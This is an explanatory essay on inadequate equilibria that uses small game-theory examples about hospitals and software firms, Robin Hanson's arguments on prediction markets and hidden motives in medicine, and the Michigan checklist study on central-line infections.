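# Inadequate equilibria in hospitals and software firms: why known improvements go unused and why firms ship now and debug later

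## What is an inadequate equilibrium?

An inadequate equilibrium is a situation that is worse than an achievable alternative but lasts because nobody gains by being the only one to leave it. The term comes from *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book by the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about why whole professions and institutions can keep doing something badly when better ways exist. Hospitals and software firms both seem to fit the description. Hospitals have for years left cheap ways of preventing infections unused, and software firms routinely ship faulty programs and fix them later. Each may be an equilibrium that no single hospital or firm can escape alone. Each may also have a simpler cause, such as a manager who would bear the trouble of an improvement and get none of the benefit, and some of what looks like failure may be a sensible trade-off. Telling these explanations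 apart takes a little game theory.

The idea of an inadequate equilibrium is much older than the name. Yudkowsky doubted that any of his basic ideas were new to economics, but he thought economists lacked a vocabulary for them. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he settled on "inadequacy analysis" for want of a better term. His publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, put the chapters online in stages during the first half of November 2017 and set 16 November as the date for the full book, according to a newsletter from MIRI (2017).

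### Stable is not the same as good

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. An unpleasant outcome can still be an equilibrium if each person has no reason to act differently, given what everyone else is doing.

Economists often compare outcomes using the Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This test is so strict that a new procedure that saves a thousand lives but leaves one official slightly worse off fails it, unless someone compensates the official.

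An equilibrium can therefore be stable even when a Pareto improvement is available. The improvement can go unused for quite different reasons, as three small examples with invented numbers show.

### Two hospitals and a record format

Suppose two hospitals often treat the same patients, and each must choose between an old format for its records and a better new one. If they choose different formats, staff at each hospital have to retype the records they receive from the other. In each cell below, the first number is hospital A's payoff and the second is hospital B's.

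| | B keeps the old format | B adopts the new format |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the old format** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A adopts the new format** | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |

If both hospitals use the old format and A switches alone, its payoff falls from 3 to 1. The same is true for B, so both using the old format is a Nash equilibrium. Both using the new format is also a Nash equilibrium, since a hospital that went back alone would drop from 5 to 1. The hospitals can stay on the old format for years even though their managers agree that both would be better off on the new one.

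A's better choice depends on the probability *p* that its managers assign to B switching. If A switches, it earns 5 when B also switches and 1 when B stays, so its expected payoff is 1 + 4*p*. If A stays, it earns 1 when B switches and 3 when B stays, so its expected payoff is 3 − 2*p*. Switching has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above 1/3.

That threshold is low. Managers with no idea what the neighbour was planning, who put the chance of its switching at 1/2, would expect 3 from switching and 2 from staying, so they would switch. With these numbers, the old format survives only if managers have some positive reason to think the other hospital won't switch, and the usual reason is that it never has. A cost of switching makes the old format harder to leave. If retraining and conversion cost each hospital 1, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though both would still be better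 off switching together (4 each instead of 3).

Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, or an assurance game. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag, a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing, and either can catch a hare worth 3 without help. Hunting the stag makes sense only for a hunter who is more than 75% sure the other will too. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. If the stag takes ten hunters and the hunt fails if even one is missing, each hunter needs to be about 97% sure of each of the other nine, assuming they decide independently.

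Much of the difficulty goes away when people can see each other move. If A switches and B's managers notice, B gains by following (5 instead of 1). A's managers can predict this, so they can go first. But a delay in B's response can still deter them. If the payoffs are yearly and B takes three years to follow, A loses 2 a year for those three years, then needs three more years on the new format to make up the loss. A manager who expects to leave within five years may reasonably decline to switch.

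The hospitals in this example rank the outcomes the same way, but real hospitals may not. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* describes two friends who want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs. Meeting at the first pub is worth 20 to Alice and 10 to Bob, meeting at the second is worth 10 to Alice and 20 to Bob, and missing each other is worth 1 or 2 to each. Both meetings are equilibria, and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. Two hospitals that have settled on A's format are in the same position if B would have preferred its own. B's managers may complain, but no other outcome would be better for both hospitals.

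### Two software firms and a release date

Suppose two firms sell competing programs. Each can test its program for a long time before releasing it, or release it quickly to get it out first and leave the faults for later.

| | Firm B releases carefully | Firm B releases hastily |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A releases carefully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A releases hastily** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

As in the hospitals' problem, both firms do better if both are careful (3 each) than if both are hasty (2 each), and a firm that becomes careful alone does worse. The difference is that the careful state is no longer stable. A firm earns 1 more by being hasty whether its rival is careful (4 instead of 3) or hasty (2 instead of 1), so the only equilibrium is for both to be hasty. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the Rand Corporation in 1950 and the mathematician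 Albert Tucker named.

Suppose the two firms' chief executives promise each other to switch to careful testing on the same day. A similar promise between the hospitals would hold, because a manager who expects the neighbour to keep it does best by keeping it too. The firms' promise would not hold. If A's executive thinks there is a probability *p* that the rival will keep it, careful release is worth 1 + 2*p* to A and hasty release is worth 2 + 2*p*. Hasty release is worth 1 more at every value of *p*, so A's executive has as much reason to break the promise when certain that the rival will keep it as when certain that the rival will not.

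Taking turns doesn't make the promise credible either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example of two farmers, one with corn that is ripe today and one with corn that will be ripe tomorrow. Each would profit from the other's help. But the farmer who receives help today gains nothing by returning it tomorrow. The other farmer knows this, so they work alone and both lose their harvests.

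A promise to release carefully can hold if breaking it has consequences. A contract that fined a firm more than 1 for hasty release would make careful release the better choice whatever the other firm did. Repeated releases can also make the promise hold. Suppose each round has a probability *d* of being followed by another, and each firm is careful until the other cheats, then hasty ever after. Cheating gains a firm 1 now and loses it 1 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), so cheating brings no net gain once *d* reaches 1/2. This assumes each firm can tell whether the other tested its product, which may not be possible with software. The table also covers only the firms' payoffs and leaves out the harm a hasty release does to users.

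### One manager and a change worth making

The last example has one hospital and one manager. Changing a procedure would benefit the patients by 10. The manager would lose 1, through extra work and quarrels with senior staff, and gain nothing. So the manager compares −1 with 0 and keeps the current procedure.

Economists call this a principal–agent problem, a conflict that arises when the person who decides is not the person who bears the result. The problem lies within a single institution, so coordinating with others would not solve it. Even if every hospital manager in the country agreed to make the change at once, each would still be worse off by 1.

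The change alone is not a Pareto improvement, since the manager loses, but it can become one when combined with a payment. If the patients, or an insurer acting for them, pay the manager 2, the manager gains 1 overall and the patients gain 8. Any payment between 1 and 10 leaves both sides better off. A better state is therefore attainable by changing the rewards, but patients who have never heard of the procedure are unlikely to propose such a change.

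Yudkowsky's own example in *Inadequacy and Modesty* is the Bank of Japan, which he believed had for years created too little money. The bank's governors would not have earned more if the economy had grown, and nobody outside the bank could set the policy for them. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the governors' incentives with scores he admits are made up. Tight money is the respectable policy, so a governor who chooses it gets +10 if the economy booms and 0 if it collapses. Loose money also brings +10 in a boom, but −10 in a collapse, because everyone had warned against it. If a governor thinks tight money has a 20% chance of producing a boom, loose money needs a chance above 60% to be the better choice for the governor's reputation. A governor guided by these scores would therefore reject a policy that raised the chance of a boom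 from 20% to 55%.

The illustration works as reasoning about incentives even if the bank was not actually wrong. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, reported a mistake in the book that he thinks undermines one of its key points, so the book's factual examples need checking one by one.

An even simpler possibility is that the person in charge would lose nothing by acting. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson guessed that about two thirds of his struggles with bureaucracies had ended at one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to.

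### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

In many parts of life, when a better way exists, an outsider comes in and profits from it. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a city full of rich people who love Thai food, with plenty of Thai chefs and cheap ingredients. The city will have a Thai restaurant, because anyone who noticed the lack of one could get rich by opening it. This reasoning doesn't hold everywhere, or nothing could be badly run for long. Yudkowsky separates three properties to show where it fails.

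A market is *efficient* relative to an observer who cannot predict the average change in its prices. The price of a large company's shares may jump tomorrow, but an ordinary investor can't tell today whether it is too low or too high. If it were either, professionals with more money and better computers would already have traded on the mispricing until it disappeared.

A market is *inexploitable* if nobody can make unusual profits in it, even when its prices are wrong. His main example is housing. A boom town might have 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who think prices can only rise, and 10,000 investors who can see that a fall is coming. The optimists bid against one another until half of them drop out. The investors can refuse to buy, but they cannot bet against the houses, because nobody can short-sell a house (borrow it, sell it, and buy it back after the price has dropped). So the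 houses stay overpriced, and the many people who know it cannot profit from it. If a house were priced far below its future value, any of those investors could profit by buying it.

*Adequacy* concerns results other than profit, and it always relates an amount spent to an amount obtained. In Yudkowsky's terms, a part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken all the obvious opportunities to save that many lives at that price. If such an opportunity remains unused, that part of society is inadequate at that rate. It may still be adequate at another rate or at producing something else, so calling it "inadequate" means little without specifying both quantities.

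A system can easily be inexploitable in money but inadequate in lives, as Yudkowsky shows with a toy model of academic research. A project needs a researcher and a funder. Researchers want citations, and there are enough of them that somebody will take up any visible project offering two citations per day of work. If funders care only about human welfare, a project that would do enormous good but attract few citations might go untouched for a while. It wouldn't stay that way for long, because one researcher willing to give up some citations could take it on, and the funders would gladly pay. But suppose the funders want prestige, which Yudkowsky measures in "microHawkings". The going rate is 20 per dollar, so some funder will always pay $50,000 to have its name next to Stephen Hawking's. The selfless researcher then can't find a funder, and a selfless funder would have trouble finding a qualified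 researcher. One person in the right place can often make up for one fault in a system, but usually not for two at once.

In the model, researchers compete hard for citations and funders for prestige, which leaves no time or money for anything else. Yudkowsky thinks this is why newcomers misjudge such systems. They see poor results and assume that better results would win, but the people inside are competing for other rewards, which newcomers are no better at winning than anyone else.

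### Three sources of inadequacy

Yudkowsky sorts the causes under three headings, and admits that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary.

The first is decision-makers who are not beneficiaries. The hospital manager belongs here, as do the governors of the Bank of Japan.

Asymmetric information means that one side of a deal knows more about quality than the other. Used cars are the textbook case. Suppose a sound car is worth $10,000 and one car in five is worthless. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer only $8,000. Some owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price, so the share of bad cars on the market rises, buyers offer less, and more owners of sound cars drop out. Yudkowsky applies the same point to warnings. Someone who really has found a cheap way to save lives sounds much like the many people who only think they have, and a busy official has no quick way to tell them apart.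 The buyer and the official would both like to believe the people who are telling the truth, but they don't know who those people are.

The last heading covers equilibria that are worse than other equilibria, which is the two hospitals' problem. Yudkowsky's example is Craigslist, the classified advertising site. Even if every buyer and seller would prefer a rival site once everyone had moved, the first to move would find no one to trade with, so they all stay. He finds the same structure in scientific publishing. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because hiring committees look there, and the committees look there because the best work goes there. A committee that ignored the journal's name would risk hiring weaker candidates, and a researcher who published elsewhere would risk not being hired.

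### How much the label covers

Yudkowsky's term is broader than any of the standard ones, and it covers all three invented examples. The hospitals get 3 each when they could get 5, the firms get 2 each when they could get 3, and the manager leaves patients without a benefit of 10 to avoid a loss of 1. In each case the people involved could turn what they have into something better at a known rate, but they don't.

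"Coordination failure" is a narrower term than "inadequate equilibrium". It means a bad outcome that persists because people would gain by switching together but not by switching alone. In the strict sense, the better outcome must also be an equilibrium, so that people who reach it have no reason to switch back. Only the hospitals with their record formats meet that condition. The firms would gain by switching together, but each would then want to cheat, and the manager has no one to switch with.

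Yudkowsky is inconsistent about this. In one passage he calls the prisoner's dilemma a coordination problem. A few lines later he says an equilibrium is inadequate because a better *stable* state exists. By that definition, the two software firms would not count. He adds that it is not surprising when people fail to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without enforcement. His list of causes, which includes underpaid central bankers and used cars, fits only the wider meaning, as do most of the cases he discusses.

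The wider meaning may make the word too easy to apply. Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-doubt even slightly can argue that almost any institution is inadequate. Applying the label to a hospital or a software firm also doesn't show how to fix the problem. A public pledge to change together might be enough for the two hospitals, but the firms would break it and the manager would have no reason to sign.

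## What does Robin Hanson say keeps institutions stuck?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has spent decades designing new institutions and looking for people willing to try them. He and the philosopher Agnes Callard host the podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*, which released an episode titled "Inadequate Equilibria" in July 2022. In his other interviews and essays, Hanson gives several reasons why better practices go unused. In his best-known explanation, people would turn down the better practice even if it were free. Few of his reasons resemble the problem of the two hospitals, each of which would gladly switch record formats if the other did.

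### Ideas that stay in the pool

Hanson studied physics and then worked for nine years as a programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He told Wiblin and Harris in *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018) that engineers were eager for improvements, but large ones were hard to find. When he began reading social science, he seemed to find large improvements everywhere. He eventually concluded that they were easy to find because hardly anyone adopted them.

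He described the selection effect behind this to Greenberg (2023), in *Systems of governance built on prediction markets (with Robin Hanson)*. Ideas leave the pool of new ideas once people adopt them, so those that nobody adopts stay there for the next clever newcomer to rediscover. A field where adoption is rare will therefore look full of opportunities, but other people will have already noticed most of them.

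Bad ideas go unadopted too, so the fact that nobody has adopted a proposal is some evidence against it. Robert Wiblin, who conducted the 2018 interview, asked whether Hanson's ideas were worse than they looked or whether powerful people stood to lose from them. Hanson rejected both explanations. He thinks theory, laboratory experiments and even field experiments can show that a proposal is an improvement. Yet he told Greenberg that he had not persuaded anybody to run a substantial experiment with decision markets, the idea he considers his best. Firms have often tried prediction markets, a simpler version, and their experience is the best available test of his complaint.

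### Forecasts that managers would rather not have

In a prediction market, people bet on a future event, and the price serves as a forecast. Suppose a software firm lets its employees trade a ticket that pays $1 if a program is ready by 1 June. If the ticket trades at 30 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at about 30%. An employee who knows that testing is going badly can profit by selling tickets, which pushes the price down, without having to tell the boss.

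A decision market makes trades conditional on a decision. Hanson's usual example, which he also gave to Hanania in *Futarchy*, is whether a company should fire its chief executive. Investors trade the company's shares in two markets. Trades in one are void if the executive leaves by the end of the quarter, and trades in the other are void if the executive stays. If the shares trade at $50 in the "stays" market and $54 in the "leaves" market, investors think the company would be worth 8% more without its executive. The comparison can mislead if people expect the board to fire the executive only after some disaster, because the "leaves" price will then be low due to the disaster. Hanson accepts this, but says the bias disappears at the moment of decision if the traders know whatever the board knows.

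Prediction markets inside firms forecast fairly well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries that had few traders, weak rewards and possible ulterior motives among traders, all of which should in theory reduce accuracy. The markets still beat the experts' forecasts at all three firms, cutting the mean squared error by as much as 25%. Because that measure squares each error, a 25% cut makes the typical error about 13% smaller.

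Hanson counts perhaps a hundred company trials of prediction markets over several decades. He told Hanania that whenever enough people took part, the forecasts were about as accurate as the existing ones or better, the costs were modest and most users were satisfied. The organisation usually closed the market anyway. He compares a market to a very well-informed person in the executive suite who has no sense of what anyone wants to hear. Such a person would embarrass colleagues both by contradicting them in meetings and by later turning out to be right.

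In *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*, Hanson (2007) found it striking that better scheduling attracted little interest even though it promised Microsoft a big gain. He argued that people name completion dates that are too early, and that bosses like software managers who do this because an early date seems to be a sign of ability. A manager who gives an honest date then looks less able. When a project misses its date, managers can say that nobody could have foreseen the delay, but a public forecast takes that excuse away. In a remark quoted in *Heads In The Sand*, Hanson said, "We like to talk as though we wanted better forecasts ..."

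So far this is the principal–agent problem again, since the owners would gain from an accurate date and the manager would lose. But Hanson also doubts that large firms maximise profit at all. He gave Hanania a list of habits that seem to waste money, such as holding meetings with too many people, having too many people interview each applicant, and letting bosses announce their opinion before they ask for anyone else's. Any one of these might have a business reason he had missed, but he had collected about twenty. His alternative explanation is that coalitions fight each other inside large organisations. A coalition wants its own people in the meetings, and it wants them to interview applicants so that new employees feel they owe it something. Its members stay united by agreeing early to back certain projects, and a forecast that changes from week to week would put that agreement at risk.

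The problem with this theory is that almost any wasteful habit serves somebody. The 2007 slides propose a stricter method: list the possible theories, work out where their predictions differ, and check those predictions against a set of cases. The first theory on Hanson's list is that the added accuracy is not worth the time it takes. That may well be true for a firm whose typical error would shrink by 13%.

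Hanson thinks competition does punish firms that waste money, to some extent. He considers business one of the best-run parts of society, and thinks universities, churches and government agencies are often worse. But he also thinks the law has weakened competition by making hostile takeovers expensive. Suppose a badly run company is worth $100 million, and would be worth $115 million under better managers. Someone who could buy it quietly at today's price would make $15 million. In the United States, though, a bidder has to announce its intentions early, which Hanson estimates raises the price by 20% or more. The bidder would then pay at least $120 million for something worth $115 million, so the bad managers stay.

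Hanson thinks institutions and other large systems age in a similar way to software. Programmers say that software "rots", meaning that each change to suit new needs makes the next change harder, until starting over takes less work than another repair. If he is right, an institution that nobody can replace will get worse even if everyone in it is trying to improve it.

### Proposals that sound like accusations

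Some proposals fail because of what people infer about anyone who makes them. Hanson's example is cost accounting, which records what each part of an organisation spends. A manager who suggests it where nobody does it seems to be accusing somebody of stealing, and one who suggests stopping where everybody does it seems to be asking for permission to steal.

An example with invented numbers shows how the first convention sustains itself. Suppose theft goes on in 100 of 1,000 departments, and managers propose accounts in half of the departments with a thief and in 2% of the honest ones. That makes 50 proposals in departments with a thief and 18 in honest ones, so a colleague who hears a proposal should put the chance of theft at 50/68, or about 74%. Most managers of honest departments keep quiet because they don't want to insult their staff. As a result, most proposals still come from departments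 with a thief, and proposing accounts remains an insult. If every manager routinely proposed them, hearing the proposal would leave the chance of theft at 10%.

Here Hanson does describe a coordination failure in the strict sense. Both conventions are stable, and a manager who would gladly work under the better one may still have good reason not to be the first to suggest it. Hanson thinks prediction markets face the same difficulty, because a manager who proposes betting on a deadline implies that somebody is lying about it.

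The problem is worse when clients can't judge the work they pay for. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Robin's Birthday. with Arnold Brooks*, Hanson's first example is doctors, who gain by doing too much if they charge for each service and by doing too little if they receive a fixed monthly sum. Patients can seldom tell which is happening, and he thinks licensing and reputation are weak protection. He proposes combining health insurance with life insurance, so that whoever pays for the treatment also loses money if the patient dies.

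If the policy pays $500,000 on death, a treatment that lowers the chance of death by one percentage point saves the insurer $5,000 on average. The insurer should be willing to pay up to that much for it and should refuse to pay for a treatment that does nothing. Hanson would set the payout higher than most families would choose, to make the insurer's incentive strong enough.

Hanson has explained this proposal to his health economics students for years. They agree that it would work but show no enthusiasm for it. Brooks suggested that such a guarantee draws attention to the danger it guards against. A chocolate bar advertised as free of slavery once made him wonder about all the others, and an insurer that promises to care whether its customers die has a similar effect. He also imagined a police officer holding a waiter at gunpoint in case he attacks the diners, which would give the waiter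 an excellent incentive to behave but terrify the diners.

Callard put the point in terms of trust. People who trust each other agree not to check certain things, so any attempt to check looks like suspicion, even if the new arrangement would be better. A marriage in which both partners routinely proved what they said might work well, but asking a spouse to change to one would send a terrible signal.

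Hanson objects that customers in many trades accept warranties, money-back guarantees and inspections without becoming alarmed. He suspects that status makes the difference. People readily distrust car salesmen and janitors, but not doctors, lawyers or professors. At a computer laboratory where he once worked, an expensive new machine disappeared overnight and the staff suspected the janitors of stealing it. In fact, a janitor had thrown it away because a staff member had left it outside an office, where the rules said that everything was rubbish. If Hanson is right, quality checks will meet the most resistance in the most respected professions, which would make them especially hard to introduce in hospitals.

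Hanson has also tried to design a reform with no losers, to see whether people would accept it. The US government takes about 20% of a typical person's income in tax but does little to help that person earn more. Under his plan, anyone could ask the government to auction off the right to their future tax payments. The winner would have a reason to give them good career advice, which they could ignore, and the government would get its money early. In theory this is a Pareto improvement, yet many people he has asked find it disturbing. Their discomfort may be justified, since Callard noticed that the plan would give investors a reason to spy on people who now have privacy mainly because nobody is interested in them.

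### Care that other people can see

Hanson's broadest explanation is that people want something different from what they say they want. He and Kevin Simler set it out in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which covers ten areas of life. For example, people say school is for learning, but as Hanson told Wiblin and Harris, employers pay about three times as much for the last year of high school or college as for other years, although students don't learn more in it. He thinks students mainly go to school to show that they are clever, conscientious and willing to conform. They can't admit this, even to themselves, because people disapprove of bragging and because a sincere person is more convincing than a liar.

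Hanson thinks the hidden motive in medicine is to show that one cares about the patient, while patients want to be seen to have people who care about them. He compares it to giving chocolates on Valentine's Day. The giver decides how much to spend based on what would stand out from a gift by someone who cares less, not on how hungry the other person is. Only signs of quality that both people recognise count, so the giver has no reason to look for an obscure brand that tastes better. Similarly, a friend who found someone a cheap surgeon in Mexico might get little thanks.

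This would explain why patients seek so little information about the quality of their care, and why reformers fail when they take the official purpose at face value. If people claim to want health but really want to show that they care, Hanson told Greenberg, a reform that brings only more health will bore them. A successful reform has to give them more of what they secretly want while letting them keep claiming to want health.

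Hanson later added that people treat medicine as sacred. In his theory, groups hold together partly by agreeing on what is sacred. A patient close to a treatment would normally see it differently from someone far away. To keep agreeing, both view it as if from a distance, which makes them careless about detail. Money spoils this sense of sacredness because people can spend it on anything, so Hanson proposed a "sacred money" that people could spend only on things like health, education and charity. Greenberg said this sounded almost like a parody of an economist's solution, and Hanson agreed.

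One of Wiblin's objections to the medical argument was that he goes to the doctor to get well, and feels he has wasted his time if he doesn't. Hanson answered that people notice a need mainly when they can't satisfy it, and asked him to imagine being ill for weeks in a remote place with nobody to look at him. This is a weak answer, since somebody who only wanted a cure would be just as frightened there.

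Wiblin also suggested that people may simply be mistaken about how much medicine helps. They see a doctor when they feel worst and usually improve afterwards whatever the doctor does, so they credit medicine for the recovery. Hanson replied that the same illusion should make people overspend on advisers for every kind of worry, yet few people hire a romantic adviser. But the illusion should be stronger in medicine, because most illnesses pass by themselves and failing romances often don't recover. Insurance also encourages overspending, without any hidden motive. A patient who pays $20 of a $100 bill will accept any treatment that seems worth more than $20.

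### Could medicine be cut in half?

Hanson's medical argument depends on the claim that much of medicine does little for health. The United States was spending about 18% of its national income on medicine by 2018. About ten years before the 2018 interview, Hanson wrote "Cut Medicine in Half", an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. He argued that people in places that spent more on medicine were no healthier on average. Such comparisons are weak evidence, because sick populations may need more care, but he could also point to experiments in which researchers charged some people less for medicine than others. Those charged less used more medicine and did not become healthier on average.

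The classic experiment of this kind is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran in the United States from 1974 to 1982. Researchers randomly assigned families to insurance plans that either gave them free care or made them pay part of their bills, up to a yearly limit. Families with free care used substantially more medical care, but the average participant ended up about as healthy on either kind of plan. Free care did improve health for some groups, such as poor people with high blood pressure.

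The result concerns extra medicine, which can be useless even if medicine as a whole is valuable. Suppose a country buys ten units of medicine. The first four add 50, 30, 15 and 5 days to the average life, and the other six add nothing. The average unit adds 10 days, yet the country could give up its last five units and lose nothing. But if it cut half of its medicine at random, it would lose about 50 days. Halving medicine is therefore harmless only if the cuts fall on units that add nothing, or if almost no units are useful.

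According to Hanson, the health economists who replied to his essay accepted his facts but did not want to cut anything until somebody had worked out which treatments were useful. He compared them to a monkey that grabs a nut inside a gourd, can't pull its closed fist out, and won't let go even as the hunter approaches. He argues for cutting first because the people in the experiments cut their own care without expert guidance and were no less healthy on average.

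That argument depends on how well the experiments could detect harm. In a study with two groups of 2,000 people, 1% of each group might normally die. If extra medicine prevented a fifth of the deaths in one group, that group would have 16 deaths and the other would have 20. Chance alone would typically move the difference by about six deaths, so researchers could easily miss a benefit that most patients would pay a great deal for. Scott Alexander made a similar argument against Hanson in 2024, saying that trials of particular treatments show clear benefits and that the insurance experiments were too small to outweigh that evidence.

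Hanson's claim is better supported when he limits it to extra medical spending. He told Wiblin and Harris that the standard view among health economists was that such spending had very little visible effect on health. But in the birthday episode he also said that "on average, medicine doesn't work for people", a much stronger claim, before returning to extra spending in his next sentence. The experiments also didn't test a cut as large as the one in his title. Families who paid for part of their care reduced their use by far less than half, and deeper cuts might have removed the treatments that mattered.

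Large effects that cancel out could also produce a finding of no average benefit. Hospital treatment saves some patients and harms others, for instance through infections. If the gains and harms roughly balance, making care safer could do more good than cutting it.

### Can one person end a bad equilibrium by refusing?

In Minds Almost Meeting's *Reform*, Callard thought that a stable equilibrium, in which everyone has a reason to carry on as before, might end after enough people had done things that made no sense when they did them. She refuses to write blurbs, the short endorsements that publishers print on book covers, because she thinks her taste is a poor guide for other readers. Hanson asked whether her refusal did much to end the custom, and she said she refused on principle, not because she expected any effect. She compared such acts to an episode of *Star Trek* in which Spock, stranded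 in space, sends a signal he has every reason to think nobody can receive. He explains afterwards that when there is nothing rational left to do, one must do something irrational.

Hanson agreed that a move out of an equilibrium will look foolish to anyone trying to win within it, but not every foolish-looking move is useful. A public refusal can show people that others are unhappy too. Once they all know this, further refusals add little, and somebody has to offer a replacement. The replacement for blurbs might be a better system of readers' ratings that publishers could print on covers. The people who had refused to write blurbs would be its natural first supporters.

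He was less patient with pacifism. Most people already dislike war, so one more person who refuses to work for a military contractor tells them nothing new. People inside the military can make nuclear war less likely by monitoring foreign weapons or setting up better communication with other governments. Pacifists who condemn all military work discourage these people too.

Whether refusal helps depends on the game. A hospital that publicly refused to use the old record format could start a switch by convincing its neighbour that one was coming, but a software firm that publicly refused to hurry would only give its rival an advantage.

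Callard defended the uncompromising protester as part of a division of labour. Some people scream and others look for solutions, and asking the first group to compromise takes them away from their job. Hanson thought it was the wrong job. He imagined a tribe on a long journey whose members must stay together for safety. A few of them might persuade the rest to cross a stream and walk on the easier bank. Others want to lead everyone around the whole mountain range, but have never seen where it ends, or whether it does. People understand nearby ground much better than distant ground, so radical plans are more likely to rest on fantasy. He admitted that this was awkward for him, since he has radical plans of his own.

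Hanson's remedy is to try a new arrangement on a small scale, then a slightly larger one, and expand only what works. He suggested to Greenberg that a restaurant could let its staff choose the evening's specials by sticking darts in pictures of the dishes. The two dishes with the most darts would go on the menu, and the staff who had backed the better seller would share a prize. The restaurant could test this tiny decision market every night, though Hanson had not asked any restaurant to try it. He said people find small experiments boring and get excited about fighting the other side.

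In the *Reform* episode he explained this by another hidden motive. He said activists mainly want to show their values and find people who share them, and lose interest once they have done so. Callard objected that someone who really wanted to shift an equilibrium would begin the same way, by making the refusal public and looking for allies. Hanson replied that those were two steps, and that a dozen more had to follow. The disagreement could be tested by counting how many groups that have found their allies go on to organise a trial, but Hanson offered only his impression that few do.

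### A failure by whose standards?

Yudkowsky and Hanson often describe the same neglected improvement but disagree about what prevents it. Yudkowsky thinks the people who suffer from a bad system would welcome a better one, but one of three kinds of obstacle keeps them from getting it. Hanson accepts that all three exist, but if his account of hidden motives is right, many of the supposed victims would not be very interested in the better system even without these obstacles. For example, a family that uses lavish treatment to show devotion has done what it wanted to do, so the system may not have failed by the family's own standards.

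Callard resists this way of explaining people. In the *Reform* episode she said that people usually fail to achieve something good because they don't yet understand it well enough. Hanson instead looks for the selfish gain that evolution would have favoured. This difference matters to reformers because information might correct a misunderstanding but would do little about a motive that people prefer not to notice.

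Even so, hidden motives can trap the people who have them. Suppose two brothers are each choosing between modest and lavish care for their mother, and lavish care costs a brother 2 but does her no extra good. If only one brother chooses lavish care, he gains 3 in reputation and the other loses 3. If both choose modest care, each gets 0. If both choose lavish care, neither looks more devoted and each gets −2. Yet each brother does better by choosing lavish care whatever the other does, because he gets 1 instead of 0 if the other chooses modest care, and −2 instead of −3 if the other chooses lavish care. The brothers face the same dilemma as the software firms, and both lose even if reputation is all they want from the care.

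Hanson's theory suggests that families will pay for the kinds of quality that other people can see, such as a famous surgeon or a private room, and give much less attention to whether the staff wash their hands. It doesn't imply that people secretly want every bad result, since a relative's bloodstream infection does nothing to show a family's devotion.

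## Why did hospitals leave cheap ways to save lives unused?

For years, Yudkowsky's standard example of inadequacy was central-line infections. A central line is a catheter placed in a large vein, which intensive care units use to monitor very ill patients and give them drugs. Infections can enter the bloodstream through it. He wrote that these infections killed 60,000 Americans a year, and that hospitals could prevent at least half of them by enforcing a five-item checklist. Hanson had blogged about the same neglected opportunity.

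The death toll is less certain than that. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) puts it at up to 28,000 a year in US intensive care units, from about 80,000 infections. Older estimates for all hospital wards reached about 250,000 infections a year, with 12% to 25% of those patients dying, or roughly 30,000 to 62,000 deaths. Yudkowsky's figure is near the top of that range. But the checklist cost so little that even the lower figures make the neglect hard to excuse.

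### Five steps in Michigan

The critical care physician Peter Pronovost and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins University built the checklist from five practices:

- wash your hands
- use full sterile barriers, including a gown and mask for the doctor and a large drape for the patient
- clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine
- avoid the vein in the groin if possible
- take out catheters that patients no longer need

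The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, already recommended all five practices, and randomised trials had supported chlorhexidine in 1991 and full barriers in 1994.

In October 2003 the team launched a project called Keystone with Michigan's hospital association. They invited every hospital in the state with an adult intensive care unit, and 108 units agreed to take part. The final analysis covered 103 units in 67 hospitals, with 85% of Michigan's intensive care beds.

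Each unit chose at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work. The leaders joined a conference call every other week and met the other teams twice a year. Staff put the supplies for sterile catheter insertion on one cart and asked on daily rounds whether each patient still needed a catheter. If a doctor skipped a step and it wasn't an emergency, staff stopped the procedure. Infection-control staff who were independent of the unit counted infections, and the teams saw their own counts every month.

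Before the programme, the units averaged 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day). Sixteen to eighteen months after it began, they averaged 1.4. After adjusting for hospital size and type, Pronovost and colleagues estimated that the rate fell by 66%.

The most famous result is that the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 0 within three months. A median of 0 requires only that more than half of the units report no infections, so infections had not necessarily disappeared. A typical unit had about 500 catheter-days in a quarter. At the old median rate, it would expect 1.4 infections and would have none in about 25% of quarters by luck. If its true rate fell by two thirds, it would have none in about 63% of quarters, so more than half of the units would report zero.

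The study had no control group. Every team wanted to start and to choose its own date, so the researchers couldn't assign dates at random. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no figures from before the programme, mostly because they had started it immediately. The missing figures probably don't explain the result, since the 53 units with complete records improved even more, by an estimated 85%. But nobody watched the doctors insert the catheters, so we don't know which steps they adopted or which ones mattered.

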